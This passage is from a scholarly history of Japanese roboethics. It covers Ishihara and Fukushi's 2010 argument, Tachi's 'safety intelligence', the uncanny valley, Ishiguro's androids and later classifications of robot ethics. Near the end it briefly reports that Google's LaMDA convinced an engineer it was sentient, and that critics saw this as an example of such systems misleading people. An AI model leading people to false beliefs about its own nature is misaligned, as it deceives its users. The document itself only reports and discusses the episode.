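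The inclusion of law changed the basis of the claim that roboethics is distinctive. Law is more practical than either of the 2010 questions and harder to dismiss as speculation, since a court may have to deal with an injury caused by a robot whatever philosophers think of the robot's mind. It is also less obviously new, since Kurosaki had compared a robot to a fierce dog, and courts have long known how to handle those. The comparison fails only if a robot acts so independently that blaming its owner seems unfair. Ishihara thought this might happen, and that people might then want to give robots a moral status between that of animals and that of humans, which would make responsibility very complicated.

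Ishihara described in detail the proposals that the roboticist Susumu Tachi had made in 2002 to prevent this complication. Tachi proposed that a robot should have the "safety intelligence" to recognise where people are, predict how it would move if it obeyed a command, and refuse the command if the movement would be dangerous. A robot's operator should always be identifiable, so that people can see that a human is in control. Robots should also be "shadows" of human beings (*bunshin* in Japanese), not "Others" with a will and emotions of their own.

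Tachi's identifiable operator is almost the opposite of the shared accountability that Anderson and colleagues favoured. In the case of the wrong medicine, Tachi would want a named person held responsible. This gives the patient somebody to complain to and the operator a strong reason to be careful. But it may put the blame on a nurse who pressed a button, when the fault lay in how the hospital and the manufacturer had arranged the work. Safety intelligence also complicates responsibility, because a robot that can refuse a dangerous command is no longer wholly its operator's shadow. If it refuses wrongly and someone is hurt, the operator can fairly say the decision was not theirs.

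Ishihara also presented Tachi's position as a way to avoid the social problems Veruggio feared, since people would have less reason to feel threatened by a tool under their control. This seems doubtful for dependence and addiction, because people may become dependent on an obedient servant more easily than on a companion with moods of its own. Veruggio was worried about robots as servants and house stewards, and thought that addiction to them could be more dangerous than addiction to television, the internet or video games.

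### Servants, buddies and androids

The rest of the chapter in Funk and Irrgang concerns the synthetic approach, which Ishihara traced through three Japanese roboticists. Ichirō Katō's laboratory at Waseda aimed from the start to build a complete humanoid, and by 1973 it had built WABOT-1, the world's first full-scale one. Katō claimed that it had roughly the intelligence of an eighteen-month-old child. American and British researchers had also built walking machines, but mostly to extend particular human functions. Ralph Mosher of General Electric, for instance, wanted machines to supply the strength while people supplied the judgment. Early AI researchers tried to reproduce human intelligence without a body. The roboticist Rodney Brooks began his humanoid, Cog, at MIT in 1993, about twenty years after WABOT-1.

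Ishihara did not settle why Japan was so early. He noted that the historian Pauer found no direct connection between modern robots and *karakuri*, the mechanical dolls that Japanese craftsmen made from the seventeenth century on, though many writers point to them as an explanation.

Masahiro Mori, who worked with Katō on artificial hands, said in 1968 that analysing humans is not enough to understand them and that one has to make them, even if only an eye or a finger. But he didn't want to build humanlike robots, and in 1970 he explained a danger in doing so, which he called the uncanny valley. People feel more affinity with a robot as it becomes more humanlike, but when the likeness is close and still imperfect, the affinity suddenly drops and they find the robot disturbing. Mori's examples included an electric artificial hand that looks almost real, and a corpse, which he placed at the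 bottom of the valley. He advised designers to stop at a moderate likeness, before the drop, or to look for an attractive design that doesn't imitate humans at all. The large Japanese companies seem to have followed this advice, giving their humanoids human shapes and movements but plainly robotic faces.

From 2001 Ishiguro worked with Kokoro, a company that had made robot dinosaurs for museums, and moulded androids on a well-known broadcaster, an unnamed woman, his daughter and himself. He saw the uncanny valley as a discovery about human beings, because a robot that disturbs people can help a scientist find out how they recognise one another. Mori had also asked why some robots disturb people, but he wanted to design robots that don't. For Ishihara, Ishiguro's approach raised the ethical question of whether roboticists may build machines that they expect to make people uneasy. Research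 ethics already has rules for experiments that cause distress, which would cover Ishiguro's laboratory but not an android at a shop counter, where passers-by haven't agreed to take part.

Ishihara concluded that the synthetic approach forces researchers to decide what they want to reproduce. If they want to reproduce or extend part of what humans can do, they should build servants or tools under human control. Those interested in how people deal with each other will build "buddies", which communicate with people and help them. Researchers who want to find out what a human being is will build androids that are indistinguishable from humans. Japanese roboticists disagreed about which to build, and the public might disagree with all of them. Ishihara therefore wanted roboethics to include discussion of the kind of society people hope for when they introduce robots. Van der Plas and colleagues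 had already shown one way to hold such a discussion, though only for care.

The categories are useful because they connect a design decision with a view of human beings, but they overlap in practice. A care robot that lifts a resident and chats with her is both a servant and a buddy, even if the nursing home bought it only for lifting.

Ishihara left the question of robot minds to the end. He distinguished whether robots can have minds from whether it would be ethical to give them minds. He agreed with Ishiguro that robots with abilities comparable to those of humans were unlikely to appear soon, so the ethical issues were not urgent. But he thought the question still mattered, because roboticists' beliefs about the mind influence what they try to build. This is a fair answer to Nordmann, since it concerns a present effect of speculation.

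His own view was that social and ethical limits will prevent anyone from developing robots with minds indistinguishable from ours, and that ethics in this way answers the philosophical question. The forecast is uncertain, because the limits would have to restrain some of the leading people in the field. Ishiguro held that robots can reproduce the human mind, and his colleague Minoru Asada wrote in 2010 that he expected robots with some kind of mind to arrive one day. Even if the forecast is right, it doesn't answer the philosophical question, because a rule that stops people from building such a robot would explain why none exists without showing that building one is impossible.

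## How the argument was received, 2011 to 2026

### Who used the introduction, and for what

Most writers who cited Ishihara and Fukushi's introduction used it as an overview of roboethics and did not assess its claim that roboethics was a new field. The fullest assessment, though brief, is by Okamoto, who devoted a section of the 2013 survey to Ishihara and found the outline very useful for understanding what the new field consists of. Okamoto accepted that the questions about social structure and human self-understanding lay outside earlier ethics of technology, but did not test this against other technologies.

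Another part of the survey contains material for such a test. In a 2006 book on the ethics of cyborgs, Toru Takahashi argued that the idea of human dignity assumes that human life is unlike anything else. He thought this assumption becomes hard to maintain once engineers can alter the human body and reproduce parts of it. Takahashi wanted an ethics that defines people as hybrids of the human and the non-human. He had genetic engineering in mind as well as robotics, so on his account people may have to revise their view of themselves even if they never encounter a social robot.

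In the Hiroshima paper on the two ethics of robot development, Okamoto listed the special issue among the field's milestones, after the Chiba University charter. But Okamoto referred readers to *Robot Ethics*, a 2011 collection edited by the American philosopher Patrick Lin and colleagues, for the main research results. Its main themes were design and programming, military robots, law, sexual labour, and medicine and care. Neither of the 2010 questions is a separate theme, but they can arise under several of the themes. Military robots, for example, have changed what it is like to be a soldier. Okamoto reported that American drone pilots attack targets in the Middle East during working hours, go home to their families in the evening, and suffer more psychological trauma than ordinary fighter pilots.

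Outside Japan, management scholars writing about "smart robots" in 2020 cited the introduction on the origin of the word "robot" in Čapek's play, the recent emergence of roboethics as a discipline, and the possibility that social robots will alter the structure of societies. They distinguished four ways of looking at a robot: as a tool, as something people should treat ethically, as a moral agent, and as something that affects social norms and values. Ishihara and Fukushi were cited under the last. The scholars thus kept the question about social structure as one perspective among four, but reduced the question about self-understanding to a remark that robots influence humanity and its relationship with technology. They left out the comparison with neuroethics and nanoethics, on which much of the original argument rested.

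Nobody seems to have published a direct criticism of the introduction. The lack of criticism is weak evidence that readers agreed with it, since people seldom reply to a five-page editorial.

### Japan's place in the debate

In July 2012 Lin told the Japanese edition of the *Wall Street Journal* that he had wanted papers by Japanese scholars or industry experts for *Robot Ethics*, because Japan was so strong in robotics, but could not find suitable ones. The special issue, with its articles by Takanishi and Ishiguro, had appeared in English the year before *Robot Ethics*. Lin may have looked for contributors before the issue came out, but his remark suggests that it had not made Japanese work on roboethics well known abroad.

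Interest was limited in Japan too. Nakada (2012), in *Autonomous Robots and Ba*, reported that students in information ethics classes at the University of Tsukuba could not see why robot ethics mattered. Takeshi Kimura, in *What does Fusion of Robot Technology and Human mean?*, approached robots as a scholar of religion in a research programme led by the inventor of HAL, a robotic suit that increases the wearer's strength. He said he took the word "roboethics" from European researchers.

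Ishihara soon moved to other subjects. The University of Tokyo lists a project on the philosophy of psychiatry from April 2012 and another on disability and co-existence from that June. According to KAKEN, the psychiatry grant was 16.9 million yen, about four times the size of his roboethics grant. By the time his chapter on the synthetic approach came out in 2014, most of his funded work was on people with mental disorders.

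Ishihara's move from roboethics to disability and mental health was less abrupt than it looks. According to KAKEN, in 2010 he organised a research meeting on using robotics to study developmental disorders and communication. His final report on the roboethics grant, *Studies in fundamental issues in roboethics*, again mentioned the ethics of applying robotics to developmental studies. In the preface to a booklet from the disability project, he rejected the idea of treating disability as material for philosophers and wanted to use philosophy to find out what disability is. He later wrote a book on mental disorder that recommends what Sakakibara (2020), in *Classification and dialogue*, calls a "dialogical approach". From 2019 to 2024 he led a project on dialogue in mental health care, according to KAKEN's *2023 Fiscal Year Final Research Report*. Fukushi was working in science policy, so neither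 of them was working mainly on roboethics while the field grew.

Roboethics grew quickly. Rafael Capurro, a philosopher of information ethics, prepared a survey of the field for a workshop at Tsukuba in September 2009, when the subject was relatively new. He told Weng in *Quest for roboethics an interview with Prof Rafael Capurro* that so much had appeared since then that he decided to keep updating the survey. By 2020 it had sections on robot cars, cyber warfare, healthcare robots and robot law.

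### Other ways to classify robot ethics

Capurro's survey *The Quest for Roboethics* (2011) includes the abstract of a 2006 paper in which Peter Asaro distinguished the ethical systems built into robots, the ethics of the people who design and use them, and the ethics of how people treat robots. Asaro thought that a good robot ethics should address all three together, by treating a robot as part of a system of people and machines. Kukita made nearly the same division in 2009, but thought that only the rules for robots and the treatment of robots raised questions peculiar to the field.

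Kukita's view would split the 2010 argument in two. The nursing home's decision to buy a care robot and the manufacturer's decision about how to build it would belong to existing engineering ethics. The change in people's moral and social views once such robots are common would still be new, but it would belong to the ethics of how people treat robots.

The question about self-understanding would change more. Kukita doubted that robots would become moral agents, or beings with interests of their own, because current artificial intelligence had no intentions or purposes. Yet he saw a point in trying to program morality into them. Biologists use computers to reproduce processes that nobody can observe directly, such as the evolution of behaviour, and Kukita proposed studying how human morality arises and develops in the same way, an approach he called "synthetic ethics". Ishihara and Fukushi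 had seen a change in human self-understanding as an effect of robotics, while Kukita saw it as a reason to do the research. The two views are compatible, but Kukita's is more a programme for the science of morality than an ethics of technology.

How people should treat robots did become a substantial subject. *The Moral Consideration of Artificial Entities*, a review of writing on whether such entities deserve moral concern, covers items from 106 journals. The largest share, 9 per cent, appeared in *Ethics and Information Technology*, a journal on the ethics of computing, although Kukita thought the subject was peculiar to robot ethics. American institutions produced 36 per cent of the items and British ones 15 per cent. Japan is not among the five countries that produced more than ten.

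In 2011 the American philosopher John Sullins described roboethics as a recent offshoot of computer ethics. He said roboethicists work out how computer ethics must change when a computer can move about and act directly on its surroundings. His list of open problems included versions of both 2010 questions, which were whether people who accept a machine's imitation of friendship will become worse at friendship with one another, and what kind of society hands over the care of its old people to machines. But he did not define the field by these questions, and he considered military robots by far the most important topic.

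On this classification, robots are new because they have bodies. This works well for a care robot's physical tasks, since a robot that lifts a resident out of bed can drop her and an ordinary computer can't. It works badly for conversation, because a tablet on the bedside table could also talk to her in the evening, and her daughter might have the same trouble explaining what the tablet lacked. If so, the question about self-understanding already arises in computer ethics.

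Kojiro Honda (2022), in *From Engineering Ethics to Robot Ethics*, started from industrial accidents. In 1981 a worker at a Kawasaki factory climbed over a safety fence to check a faulty robot and accidentally switched it on, and its arm pushed him into a machine that killed him. Engineers prevent such deaths mainly by fencing robots off and installing switches that cut the power when someone opens the fence. Engineers can't fence off a robot in a living room, but they can make its surfaces soft and limit its force, as the makers of HAL did to protect the wearer's joints. Honda regarded all these measures as part of existing engineering ethics, whose highest value is the public's safety, health and welfare.

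Honda thought other problems would not fit that framework. Babies follow a humanoid robot's gaze, much as they follow their parents' eyes to learn what to attend to, so even a perfectly safe robot might affect a child's development. For such cases Honda borrowed a distinction from the Dutch legal theorist Mark Bovens. Passive responsibility means answering for what one has done, usually after an accident, while active responsibility means asking beforehand what one should do. Dutch philosophers of technology had complained that engineering ethics was mostly about the passive kind, and wanted designers to consider in advance how a product would affect people's lives.

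This would make the claim to novelty more modest and easier to defend. Designers of every product have active responsibility, as Honda acknowledged, and robots only make it more urgent. Robot ethics would then extend engineering ethics, and the 2010 questions would be ones for designers to ask early. The approach suits the case of the baby and the robot, but it helps less with the combined effect of many nursing homes' purchases, which no designer decides.

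Honda also suggested that Japan had fallen behind in robot development partly because it was slow to discuss the ethics. In his example, an engineer at Panasonic explained that the company had the technology for a robot vacuum cleaner but could not guarantee complete safety. The machine might bump into the family's Buddhist altar and knock over a candle. This example supports a narrower conclusion, because the company was afraid of being liable for the fire, and a clear rule on liability might have reassured it more than a debate on ethics.

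Nakada objected to the whole direction of Western roboethics. He thought Western writers concentrated on whether robots are autonomous, and could therefore be responsible, without making clear what "autonomous" means. A walking robot that adapts to rough ground is autonomous as a physical object, but it depends on people for its purpose. Nakada called these different levels of *ba*, a Japanese word for "place", and accused Sullins of confusing them in his conditions for a robot to count as a moral agent. At a further level, ethicists have to examine their own assumptions, because they are the ones who attribute autonomy to the robot.

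Nakada also criticised Japan. Sony advertised AIBO as an autonomous robot that acted on its own judgement, and he knew of nobody there who had asked what this meant. He worried that a company's intentions might enter its customers' minds through what seemed to be a pet's intentions.

The objection mostly does not apply to the 2010 argument, which did not depend on autonomy. It applies better to Ishihara's later view that legal responsibility for autonomous robots is one of the field's distinctive problems. Nakada would also add to the question about self-understanding, because researchers who study how robots change people's view of themselves have their own self-understanding, which affects what they find. Nakada's alternative is harder to use. It draws on the philosophers Kitarō Nishida and Martin Heidegger, and gives a nursing home manager little guidance on how to use a robot.

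### Robot ethics and the ethics of AI

Scholars still use the name "roboethics", but they disagree about where it belongs. *Fairness and Bias in Robot Learning* (2022) calls it an "emerging field", twelve years after Ishihara and Fukushi did, and treats it as an example of practical ethics. In *Ethics of Social Robotics*, the roboticist Carme Torras defines robot ethics as a subarea of applied ethics. *Ethical governance of AI-based humanoid carebots* places roboethics within machine ethics and also argues for another ethics, of "techno-care", so Parens and Johnston's worry about the multiplication of fields evidently still applies.

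Much of roboethics now overlaps with the ethics of AI. In their 2025 review *Human-robot dynamics*, Boch and Thomas describe social robotics as an application of AI and base their advice to designers on four principles for trustworthy AI. This is reasonable, since the software in a social robot raises the same problems of bias and privacy as other software, but it leaves less for a separate field of roboethics to cover than in 2010.

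Torras gives one reason to keep AI ethics and roboethics somewhat separate. Companies introduced AI so fast that the ethical rules came late and are hard to reconcile. Social robots are spreading much more slowly, which gives ethicists time to think before the robots are widespread. Ishihara had made early attention a defining feature of roboethics in 2009. The slow market weakened his case in one respect, but it has also helped his case by leaving time for that early attention.

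She also finds that most work on the ethics of social robots considers only the robot and its user, or perhaps a carer, and neglects society as a whole. She attributes this to robotics researchers having written most of this work, and sees some improvement since philosophers and social scientists joined them. On this evidence, the question about social structure was a good one that few people took up.

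Both questions are prominent in recent work on socially disruptive technologies, meaning those that upset established practices, norms and concepts. In the chapter *Social Robots and Society* (2023), Sven Nyholm and colleagues discuss the social and conceptual disruption that robots may cause, two kinds that correspond fairly closely to the questions of 2010. Socially, robots may crowd out human company, and people may start to copy how robots behave. People may also have to reconsider concepts such as care, friendship or a relationship.

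One of the chapter's examples involves both. A care robot gets the weather wrong when advising an old woman on what to wear, and she falls ill. Her family complains to the company, which points to the small print, under which customers use the robot at their own risk. The robot had taken the role of a companion, but nobody can blame it as they would blame a careless friend. According to Nyholm and his co-authors, people may then have to either revise their idea of responsibility to accommodate machines or limit the roles machines may take.

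Chatbots can also cause conceptual disruption. The chapter's examples include LaMDA, a Google system whose conversation convinced Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer, that it was a sentient person with a claim to rights. Critics replied that the transcripts showed only how easily such systems can mislead people. LaMDA led people to argue about what makes someone a person, even though it had no face, voice or body.
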